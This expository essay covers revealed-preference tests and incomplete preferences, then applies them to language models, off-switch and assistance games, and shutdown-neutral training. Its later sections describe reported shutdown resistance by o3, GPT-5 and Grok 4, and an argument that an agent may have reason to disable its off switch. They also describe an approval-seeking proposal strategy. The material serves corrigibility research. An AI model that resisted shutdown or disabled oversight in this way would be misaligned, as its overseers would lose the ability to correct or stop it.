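The score does not always identify which choice was the mistake. If an agent takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, removing any one of these choices leaves a record that fits a ranking. A cycle also doesn't show that the agent chose at random. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) describes an agent that takes x over y, y over z, z over x, and x from all three. No ranking fits these choices, but a simple two-stage rule does: drop z whenever y is available, then take the first remaining option in the order z, x, y. Such rules are flexible, however. Twelve versions of the two-stage rule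 fit these four choices, and they don't all imply the same preferences.

The score can also separate the three standards for a record if we change which rankings count. Suppose again that the agent with the four flats has the true ranking B, D, A, C, but knows only that A is better than C and B is better than D. The table shows how many of its eleven choices would have to change if it followed each of three orders.

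| Order followed | To fit any ranking | To fit a ranking that keeps what it knows | To fit its true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, A, B | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B, D, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers normally report the number in the first column. To find the number in the second, an observer would have to add to the list the comparisons the agent knows, and then look for cycles.

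### What random choices would score

Passing a test means little if almost any record would pass it. If a record contains only one choice between A and B and one between C and D, it fits a ranking whatever the agent chose. The table shows how quickly the test becomes harder to pass when an agent chooses once from every menu of two or more options.

| Options | Menus | Possible records | Records that fit a strict ranking | Chance that random choices fit |
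|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 26 | About 310 billion | 120 | About 1 in 2.6 billion |

With three options, the Houtman-Maks score is also uninformative because it can never exceed 1. Even if an agent chose at random, at least three of its four choices would fit some ranking, so 75% consistency is the worst possible result.

The usual remedy is to simulate agents that choose at random from the same menus. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure that subtracts the share of random agents who pass a test from the share of real subjects who pass. If 80% of real subjects pass and 75% of random agents do, the result is only 5 percentage points.

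### Choices under a budget

Many tests use a consumer who divides a budget between goods, so the menu contains every bundle the consumer can afford. Suppose the consumer buys bundle xⁱ at prices pⁱ. If another bundle xʲ would have cost no more at those prices, the purchase reveals that xⁱ is at least as good as xʲ. If xʲ would have cost less, the purchase reveals that xⁱ is strictly better, because the consumer could have bought xʲ and had money left over to buy more.

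The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one. A list of known preferences must meet the same requirement to have a completion. Under Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of each good would produce those purchases. Without the condition that utility increases, a function that gave every bundle the same utility would fit every record.

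If GARP holds, one can give each purchase a number Uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pⁱ·(xʲ − xⁱ),

where pⁱ·x is the cost of x at prices pⁱ. The following function then fits the record:

u(x) = the smallest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ pⁱ·(x − xⁱ) over all purchases i.

It gives xⁱ a utility of Uᵢ. Any other bundle the consumer could have afforded at the time cost no more than xⁱ, so its utility is at most Uᵢ. Each purchase is therefore the best one available.

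*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example of a violation. Three goods first cost $2, $1 and $4, and a consumer buys 1, 1 and 2 units of them for $11. The prices then change to $2, $3 and $1, and the consumer buys 1, 2 and 1 units for $9. The second bundle would have cost only $8 at the first prices, and the first bundle only $7 at the second prices. Each purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for its bundle over the other.

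Several indices measure how serious the violation is. The money pump index adds the $3 and $2 that a trader could extract and divides the sum by the $20 the consumer spent, which gives 25%. Afriat's cost-efficiency index shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the violations disappear. Here the budgets must shrink to about 78%, which leaves $7 in the second budget, just enough to buy the first bundle. An Afriat index of 1 means that the record satisfies GARP, either as it stands or after an arbitrarily small reduction in the budgets.

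As with menus, some sets of budgets make the test too easy to pass. If prices stay the same and only income changes, a consumer who always spends everything cannot violate GARP. Violations are possible only when some of the budgets cross.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses a demanding test from an earlier experiment, in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided their wealth between three securities at widely varying prices. Each security paid out in one of three states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was divided between the other two. Only 20 subjects (13%) satisfied GARP perfectly, but at least 68% came close, scoring above 0.9 on the cost-efficiency index. When Dembo and colleagues also required the utility function to be an expected utility with all three states equally likely, only 29% scored above 0.9.

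Satisfying GARP is therefore easier than maximizing expected utility. A subject might always buy more of the security with the known probability than of the cheaper of the other two. If the cheaper one pays in state 1, an expected utility maximizer would do this only if state 1 had a probability below 1/3. If the prices are swapped so that the state 3 security is cheaper, state 3 must also have a probability below 1/3. The two probabilities add up to 2/3, so they cannot both be below 1/3. But the choices can still satisfy GARP, because neither bundle was affordable when the subject chose the other.

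### Letting people decline to choose

Most experiments require subjects to choose from every menu, so a subject who cannot compare two options has to pick one anyway. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether forcing a choice makes people look less consistent. In two experiments, they showed subjects all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, one randomly drawn menu counted, and one subject in four won a headset. Deferring on that menu cost a winner £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

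| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 128 | 154 |
| Choices contain no cycle | 57% | 71% |
| Average Houtman-Maks score | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Average score of random choices | 10.89 | 8.98 |

Both groups came far closer to a ranking than random agents did. The difference between the two groups is smaller than it looks, because subjects who deferred made fewer choices and had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Random agents passed almost 10% of the time on the menus where the subjects who deferred did choose, and practically never on the full set of menus. Correcting for this with Selten's measure reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a third experiment, with pairs of lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the groups.

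The option to defer was linked to a larger increase in consistency among indecisive people. Subjects also answered a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

About a third of the subjects who were allowed to defer did so at least once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether these subjects' choices were better explained by a full ranking or by an incomplete preference combined with a rule of choosing an option only when it beats all the others. The second explanation came closer for 81% of them. That alone is weak evidence, since a subject with a full ranking should never defer, but the second explanation also fitted 30% of them perfectly. One subject chose v over w and y, and z over w and y, but deferred when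 offered v and z or all four options. The agent with the four flats would behave similarly if it could defer instead of guessing.

*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) reports that Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* also found more consistency when people did not have to choose. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's own experiment, all 308 subjects could avoid choosing at a small expected cost. They saw the same 15 menus of lotteries five times without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Dohmen and Gerasimou interpret this as learning, although an agent that only remembered and repeated its earlier picks would also become more consistent.

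### Separating ties from missing comparisons

A subject who is willing to take either of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, studied indifference by letting 138 subjects select as many options as they wanted from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Subjects who selected everything on the menu that determined their reward received one of its options at random, so they had a reason to leave out anything they liked less.

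The average Houtman-Maks score was 10.8, meaning that more than a fifth of a typical subject's choices had to change to fit a ranking. Scores for headsets were much better, but that test was easier. On a menu of four options, subjects could give only four different answers in the headset test, compared with 15 in this one. None of the 10,000 simulated random agents scored below 25. Gerasimou counted the 100 subjects who scored 15 or less as approximately following a ranking. For 83% of them, the best-fitting ranking had at least one tie.

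The incentives in this experiment don't separate ties from missing comparisons, because a subject who can't compare two options may also be happy to let chance decide. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) addresses this by extending the Houtman-Maks score to three models: following a ranking, taking all undominated options, and choosing only when one option is best. The model that requires the fewest changes is the best explanation. A similar comparison produced the earlier estimate that incomplete preferences best explain the choices of 22% of subjects.

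In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), subjects chose between a lottery with known probabilities and a bet with unknown ones, or let a random device choose for them. About half behaved in a way that fitted incomplete preferences but not models with complete ones. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, these subjects used the random device more than once. In a follow-up, half of such subjects never paid a small amount to use it, as one would expect if they lacked a preference. But about a third always paid, which suggests that they liked randomizing. The share of people with incomplete preferences may therefore be well below half.

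Randomizing can also come from uncertainty about a ranking. *Completing incomplete preferences* (Qiu, 2019) models an agent that considers several utility functions and dislikes disagreement between them. In one example, two functions are equally likely. An option is worth 1 under one and 0 under the other, while a sure payment is worth the same under both. The agent takes the option if the payment is worth less than about 0.27, the payment if it is worth more than 0.5, and otherwise prefers a lottery between them. In Qiu's experiment, the vast majority of subjects randomized at least twice when choosing between €20 in a month and an immediate sum of €20 or less. An agent with partly known preferences could randomize this way as easily as one with incomplete preferences.

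### Coherent arbitrariness

Orderly choices can also follow from an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, and some of their answers led to real purchases.

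Students whose irrelevant number was in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. But whatever their number, more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know how the two products compared with each other but not how either compared with money, much as the agent with the flats knows which rent it prefers but not which city.

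Ariely and colleagues suggest how a person's first choice could make later choices consistent. Someone might consider any price between $5 and $30 reasonable for an average wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If they happen to accept the average wine at $25, the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to them. A person who remembered every choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if they had no ranking to begin with. This is the same policy as completing a list of known preferences one choice at a time.

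In a second experiment, 132 subjects heard a 30-second scream through headphones, so that they could experience exactly what they were valuing. Some first said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All subjects then stated the payment they would need to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 for those given no figure.

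Later work found smaller anchoring effects. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* reports that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a failed replication. After repeating one of the original studies, Maniadis, Tufano and List urged caution about initial findings in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early reports. Paying subjects according to their answers made no clear difference.

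The threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is therefore probably not typical. But a weak effect of one irrelevant number doesn't show that people already had a ranking, because something else may have determined their first choice. The original effect is still enough to show that orderly later choices are poor evidence of a prior ranking.

### Rational arbitrariness or an unknown ranking

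*Choices without preferences* argues that several apparent anomalies are sensible ways to act on incomplete preferences. These include coherent arbitrariness, sticking with the status quo, the sunk cost effect, and the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an item than they would pay to get it. According to the paper, the endowment effect occurs because people who can't compare a mug with a sum of money are reluctant to make an arbitrary trade. Psychologists usually explain it by loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

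In the paper's test of this, 470 students each imagined one of four situations involving a mug. The table shows the average cutoffs they gave.

| Question | Average cutoff |
|---|---|
| Above what price would you sell your mug? | $11.23 |
| Below what price would you buy the mug? | $7.02 |
| Above what sum would you take the money rather than the mug? | $9.50 |
| Below what sum would you take the mug rather than the money? | $7.36 |

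The last two questions describe the same choice, but the answers differed by $2.14. Reluctance to commit to an answer in a range of uncertain values can explain this gap, while loss aversion can't, because nobody owned the mug. The gap between selling and buying was about twice as large, at $4.21, which suggests that ownership may also matter, although the difference between the two gaps was not quite significant.

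A commenter on *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* offers a simpler explanation. If not trading has some general advantage, such as avoiding regret, people should keep what they have when they slightly prefer the alternative, as well as when they lack a preference. They would then do so even if they could compare everything. This explains the larger gap better than the smaller one, which involved no trade.

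The paper's simulations show why an agent might adopt such policies. Agents held two goods and received 50 offers to trade. They preferred one good to another only if it was better on both of two scales. Agents that followed precedents often ended up with clearly better goods than agents that chose at random when their preferences didn't settle a comparison, and never with clearly worse ones. Agents that declined every trade not required by their preferences did almost as well, ending up clearly worse than the followers of precedent in only 0.34% of runs. When each precedent had a 10% chance of being lost in each round, declining trades became the better policy, so a forgetful agent may do better by keeping what it has.

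All these policies would also suit an agent that has a ranking but doesn't know it. Telling the two cases apart requires seeing how people's choices change as they learn. If people have a ranking to discover, those who start from different anchors should come to choose according to their own earlier tastes, and the anchor's effect should fade. Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the effect. In a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, three studies suggest that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. This evidence favours arbitrariness, but it is not conclusive, because someone can know exactly how unpleasant a sound is and still not have worked out how it compares with 50 cents.

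Demand for information is another clue, since only an agent with something to discover should pay for it. Subjects in the second headset experiment deferred about as often as those in the first, even though only those in the first could try the headsets before their final choice. This suggests that many were not waiting for information about the headsets. But they could still have used the time to think, and deferring cost less in the second experiment.

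A more direct test would assign people's first choices at random, let them try all the options, and then let them choose again without penalty. Their final choices should depend on the assignment if they were following precedent, but not if they had a ranking from the start. Even this test would not be conclusive, because trying the options might create a preference that was not there before.

### Tests of language models

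Researchers now apply the same tests to language models, which can answer thousands of questions without tiring. If they ask each question in a separate conversation, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so any consistency must come from something stable in the model or the questions.

An influential example is *Utility Engineering* (2025) by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) says they fitted a Thurstonian model to a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome an average utility plus random noise, so the language model should usually pick the outcome with the higher average but sometimes pick the other.

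*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The questions covered religions, animals, countries and policies. Researchers fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. These predictions were correct 94.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and subject.

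Such accuracy shows that one ranking captures most of a model's choices, but the model may still lack a settled preference between many pairs of outcomes. Suppose a model followed a ranking of 100 outcomes, but chose at random between any two outcomes no more than five places apart. These close pairs make up about 10% of all pairs, and the ranking would mispredict the choice in about half of them. It would still predict about 95% of choices correctly, even though the model had no settled preference between any outcome and its neighbours.

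*Multiple latent orderings* tests whether noise alone can explain the inconsistencies. If noise were the only cause, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The paper finds violations even when the wording and the order of the options stay the same. A mixture of rankings could produce them, just as three equally likely rankings of cities can leave an agent two-thirds sure that it prefers city A to B, B to C, and C to A.

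Whether a record fits a ranking also depends on how much agreement the test requires. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models rank seven moral principles by asking them which violations are worse. Its weaker standard requires a model to agree with one ranking at least half the time on every pair, and its stricter standard requires at least 90%. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and only about 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices fit any ranking, so the weaker standard is hard to meet by chance. But a model could meet it while favouring the higher-ranked principle in only 51% of its answers on each pair.

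Language models have also done well on tests with budgets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 allocated budgets in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The model's average cost-efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. However, each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which made violations less likely. In another study, telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert substantially reduced its consistency.

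The order of the options can make a record of choices consistent as well as inconsistent. Suppose a researcher asks a model about every pair once, always listing the options alphabetically, and the model always picks the first. The record fits an alphabetical ranking perfectly. If the researcher asks again with the order reversed, and the model still always picks the first option, the new record fits the opposite ranking perfectly. The researcher has to combine the two records to see that the model responded only to position.

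*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds a milder version of this problem. The models it tested chose coherently between investment portfolios when the economic content varied, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when their labels or positions changed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that the preferences one gets also depend on the model and how one asks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of revealed-preference tests as sensitive to the prompt, model, version and subject.

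When a question offers only two answers, a model has to pick one even if it neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good. Adding "no preference" as a third answer would let researchers use the methods they use with people who can defer a choice. They could then improve one option slightly and ask again, to distinguish ties from missing comparisons. But a model might answer "no preference" because it was trained to avoid taking sides, even when its other choices revealed a clear preference.

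For a language model, a high score is evidence that its answers are close to rationalizable in the format tested. Judging whether they are faithful would require separate evidence of what the model knows about its preferences. Accuracy is even harder to judge, because a ranking fitted to a model's answers can't provide independent evidence that the answers are right. One can still check whether the ranking predicts other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* did this and reports a gap between the models' fitted utilities and what they did.

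## Designing artificial agents whose objective is only partly known

A designer can deliberately build an agent that has incomplete knowledge of its own preferences. In an assistance game, a person and an artificial agent share one utility function, but only the person knows it. The agent tries to maximize that function, so it has an objective from the start but must learn how that objective ranks its options. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell developed these games in 2016 and 2017.

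Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the design with three principles. The agent's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from the person's behaviour. The agent's preferences are partly known if the person has a full ranking, but if the person's preferences are incomplete, the agent's are too, and learning will not complete them.

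### Acting or asking

Suppose an agent could take an action that is worth 10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the agent off. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges correctly will allow the action only when it is worth 10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring is worth 3.2 more than acting because the person prevents the bad result, so the agent has a reason to defer even without a separate desire to obey.

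If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 8e = 6 − 9.2e.

Deferring is better than acting only if e is below about 0.35. A more confident agent would tolerate fewer errors before it stopped deferring. If the probability that the action is good were 0.95, acting would be worth 9.1 and deferring 9.5 − 9.9e, so the agent would defer only if e were below about 0.04. If the agent were certain that the action was good, deferring could never be better than acting. The main lesson of the 2017 paper on the off-switch game was that an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working if it is unsure what the person wants and trusts the person to know.

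Benavoli and colleagues add an account of where the agent's uncertainty comes from. In their version, which they first developed in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the agent a list of past choices, some of them mistaken. The agent uses the list to estimate the probability of different utility functions, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. They prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is always optimal for an uncertain agent. If the person makes mistakes, an agent that is certain of the utility function never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if it expects to gain more from the person's knowledge than to lose from the mistakes.

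An agent can also fail to defer because it discards its uncertainty. If it treats its best estimate of the action's value, 2.8, as certain, it will value deferring at 2.8(1 − e) and never defer, although deferring to a reliable person would be worth 6. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the agent learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Agents that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, unlike agents that also represented their uncertainty, even approximately. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not use models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks.

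Asking may also carry a penalty. If e is 0.1, deferring is worth about 5.1, so the agent will ask only if the penalty is less than about 2.3. An agent that is certain what the person wants will not ask if there is any penalty, however small, even if the person never errs. People who want to keep control therefore have a reason not to penalize an agent for asking.

The agent must also decide what to propose. Suppose it can propose either the risky action or a safe one that is certain to be worth 1. It will propose the risky action, which is worth 6, if it wants the best expected result after a reliable person decides, but the safe one if it wants the best chance of approval. Benavoli and colleagues call the approval-seeking strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, which are profitable for companies that charge by use.

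These results assume that the person knows at least as much as the agent about the action's effects. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that an agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, suppose the agent has evidence that the action is 95% likely to be good, but can't share it, and the person thinks the probability is 30%. The person expects the action to be worth −2.6 and would switch the agent off, so deferring is worth 0, while the agent expects 9.1 from acting. If its evidence is sound, acting serves the person's interests, but the person can't easily distinguish this agent from an overconfident one, which would also disable the switch. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail when the agent and the person hold different beliefs.

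### People who are torn

An assistant may also learn from someone who has no ranking to report. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utility functions, who can't compare two options if each is better under one of them. Developers often train language models on data that can't record this, because an annotator sees two answers and has to pick one. The developers then train a reward model to predict which answers people will pick.

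Suppose option x is better than y by 5 under the first of a person's two functions and worse by 4 under the second. When forced to choose, the person gives the first function a weight w and the second 1 − w, where w varies between occasions with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The person picks x whenever w is above 4/9, which is about 71% of the time. If x were better by 5 under the first function and by 1 under the second, the person would pick it every time.

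An agent that assumes the person has a single function will treat the 29% of choices that favour y as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the weights vary only a little, such choices look almost exactly like those of someone with one utility function who chooses with random errors. The probability of picking x is approximately

Φ( (w̄d₁ + (1 − w̄)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where d₁ and d₂ are x's advantages over y under the two functions, w̄ and τ are the average and standard deviation of w, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The apparent noise, τ|d₁ − d₂|, is 0.9 when the advantages are 5 and −4, but only 0.4 when they are 5 and 1.

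The person can lose control as a result, even though they have made no mistakes and have only had to answer questions to which they had no answer. If the agent assumed a 29% error rate in the earlier off-switch case, it would value deferring at about 3.3 instead of 6. At 40%, it would value deferring at 2.3 and act without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that people should be able to say that they can't compare two options, and that the agent should be able to learn several utility functions at once. In one demonstration, their method used 100 choices among 60 options to recover two hidden functions, up to changes that would leave the choices the same. They also prove that when payoffs have several dimensions, no alternative dominates deferring to a person who makes no mistakes.

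That result is weaker than it may seem, because an agent can have other undominated options. Suppose the action is worth 10 under one of the person's two functions and −8 under the other, and switching the agent off is worth 0 under both. In the model, the person allows the action only if it is better under both functions, so here they would switch the agent off, and deferring is worth 0 under both. Neither acting nor deferring dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided agent takes no action, but an agent free to take any undominated option could act without asking.

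Another agent might serve a person who has only one function, which the agent knows to be one of those two. For this agent, asking is worth (10, 0), because the person knows which function is right. Asking is at least as good as acting or switching off under both functions, and strictly better than each of them under one, so the agent knows it should ask without assigning probabilities. The first agent works with the same two functions, but asking doesn't help it because its person has no answer.

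A person with a full ranking may also be unable to choose because two options are too close to tell apart. If forced to pick, this person will sometimes pick the lower-ranked option, and the agent would be right to treat that as a mistake. An agent that knows only that someone could not choose doesn't know whether to look for more evidence or accept that there is none to find.

### What recommendations reveal

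Someone who takes an agent's advice may want to know how the agent ranks the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies an adviser that has a strict ranking but may misread the menu. For instance, someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization might get a paper from a political science journal, because the agent defines economics more broadly. The model assumes only that if one menu is part of another, the agent's reading of the smaller menu is part of its reading of the larger one.

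This is enough to infer some preferences. If the agent recommends B from one menu and A from a larger menu that includes the first, it must rank A above B. It considered B in the smaller menu, so it also considered B in the larger one, and it still recommended A. Kops and Tsakas prove that an agent's recommendations fit the model exactly when the comparisons inferred this way contain no cycle.

The inferred ranking may still have gaps, even if the person has seen a recommendation from every menu. Suppose an agent advises on flats A, B and C. It recommends A whenever A is available and B otherwise, even when C is the only flat on the menu. It must rank A above B, but it could rank C anywhere, because it may never have considered C. A person who ranks the flats A, B, C might agree with all its recommendations from menus with A or B, even if the agent ranks C first.

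The agent's whole ranking can be identified under the stricter assumption that it reads one menu as a subset of another only when it is a subset. With finitely many options, the agent can then misread them only by swapping them consistently, such as always taking A for B, B for C and C for A. Its recommendations from one-option menus reveal the swaps, and those from larger menus then reveal its ranking. The agent may still recommend something that isn't on the menu. If it also reads every menu correctly, its recommendations satisfy WARP.

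Even then, the person learns only which ranking the agent acts on. An assistant that is still learning might be following a completion, and its recommendations wouldn't show which comparisons came from the person and which the assistant filled in.

### Optimizers and hard choices

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents face two problems with hard choices, which are choices between incomparable options. The agents can't tell these choices from ties or clear preferences (the identification problem), and they couldn't settle a hard choice by deliberation even if they recognized it (the resolution problem).

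The identification problem arises because AI agents are optimizers. Many reduce their objectives to one score. For example, the planner in a self-driving car may add up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress, then take the path with the highest total. Such a score can rank one path above another or make them equal, but it can't represent them as incomparable. Other agents use Pareto optimization, which keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. Two options can both be kept whether an agent would be indifferent between them, unable to compare them, or sure which it preferred. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be Pareto optimal.

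Randomness doesn't help identify hard choices either, because a model that gives two options equal probability might be uncertain, indifferent or unable to compare them. Wang adds that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona may describe the choice as hard without weighing any objectives of its own.

Wang describes three ways this could make agents harder to align with human values. Developers can't faithfully give an agent several values if those values have no precise exchange rate. People may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. And an agent trained on human choices may mistake arbitrary picks for preferences. Wang is less hopeful than Benavoli and colleagues about asking people to report incomparability, because most would struggle to distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty.

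Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers one option to another only if every model scores it higher, and is indifferent only if every model scores the two equally. If the models disagree, the choice is hard.

Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. One model gives price a weight of 0.4 and architecture 0.6, and the other reverses these weights.

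| Lisbon's score for price | Lisbon and Barcelona with 0.4 on price | Lisbon and Barcelona with 0.6 on price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.2 and 6.8 | 6.8 and 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 8.5 | 6.4 and 6.8 | 7.1 and 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 10 | 7.0 and 6.8 | 8.0 and 6.2 | Lisbon |

A slight improvement to Lisbon doesn't settle the choice, so the cities were not tied. The agent can still compare options that differ enough, so a larger improvement does settle it. The ensemble would also rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake, since every reasonable weighting does.

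This solution shows that the identification problem affects only some optimizers. An agent can represent preferences, ties and missing comparisons separately if it holds a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. The committees that Wentworth used to model incomplete preferences work this way, and Benavoli and colleagues have shown that an agent can learn such a set from choices. Pareto optimization on the raw objectives fails because it in effect allows any weighting, however extreme. The Pareto test gives the right results in these examples when it is applied to the scores of an ensemble with reasonable weights.

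Wang also claims that one can't identify incomparability from choices alone. Eliaz and Ok's axiom partly addresses this, because it can separate indecision from indifference if an observer sees every option the agent would accept. But neither the axiom nor the ensemble separates incomparability from ignorance. The two models might represent two acceptable ways to value the cities, or two guesses about how the person actually values them. Wang uses this difference to distinguish the ensemble from robust optimization, which assumes that one weighting is correct but unknown. The designer has to decide which interpretation applies. More evidence about the person may help, since it should narrow a set of guesses but needn't narrow a set of acceptable weightings.

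The resolution problem is harder. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation. For example, someone torn between joining a resistance movement and caring for their mother might resolve the choice by deciding which kind of person to be. To do the same, an artificial agent would have to change its own objectives, and according to Wang, no known technology lets it do this as autonomously as people can. Wang also doubts that we should want such technology, because the agent might change its objectives in ways we wouldn't accept.

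Without it, an agent can ask a person or pick arbitrarily. Wang notes that neither always works well. A self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver, and tossing a coin seems wrong when the stakes are high. But an assistant rarely needs to resolve a hard choice itself. If it just doesn't know the person's ranking, it can learn more without changing its objective. If the person is torn, they can deliberate, and the assistant can adopt the result because its objective was always to satisfy their preferences. If the assistant has to pick arbitrarily, it can remember its pick and keep later choices consistent with it, though this doesn't resolve the hard choice in Wang's sense.

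### Leaving out preferences about shutdown

Designers might also want an agent to lack certain preferences permanently. Thornley proposes this as a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains Thornley's proof that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The conditions include that the agent has transitive preferences and does not care about interference with the button in itself.

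Some language models have already resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Asking them to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so some of it may have come from unclear instructions.

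Thornley's solution is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they never prefer a long run to a short one or the reverse. Uncertainty about which length it prefers isn't enough, because the agent might find out that it prefers longer runs. Making the two lengths equally good is also fragile, since a slight improvement to one would break the tie. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes an older proposal that keeps the tie by constantly adjusting the agent's utility function, which isn't necessary if the agent doesn't rank the lengths at all, even as equal.

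Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, an agent facing uncertain results should compare options by adding up their utilities for each possible run length, without weighting each length by its probability. It would use this rule, for example, to decide whether to give up some utility to delay its shutdown.

| | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
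|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Pay to delay it | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An agent that maximized its expected score would give up some score to influence when it is shut down. An agent following Thornley's condition would not, because doing so lowers its score however long the run lasts. It therefore behaves as if it had no influence over the timing.

### Training agents to be neutral

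To train this behaviour, researchers place an agent in the same situation many times and reduce its reward for choosing a run length it has chosen often before. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest value it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that collects everything available gets about 0.95 on its second attempt if it repeats its first length, and about 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't see its earlier attempts, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, then do as well as it can in a run of that length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable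 Agents via Stochastic Choice*, proved this and tried the method on simple agents in a single grid.

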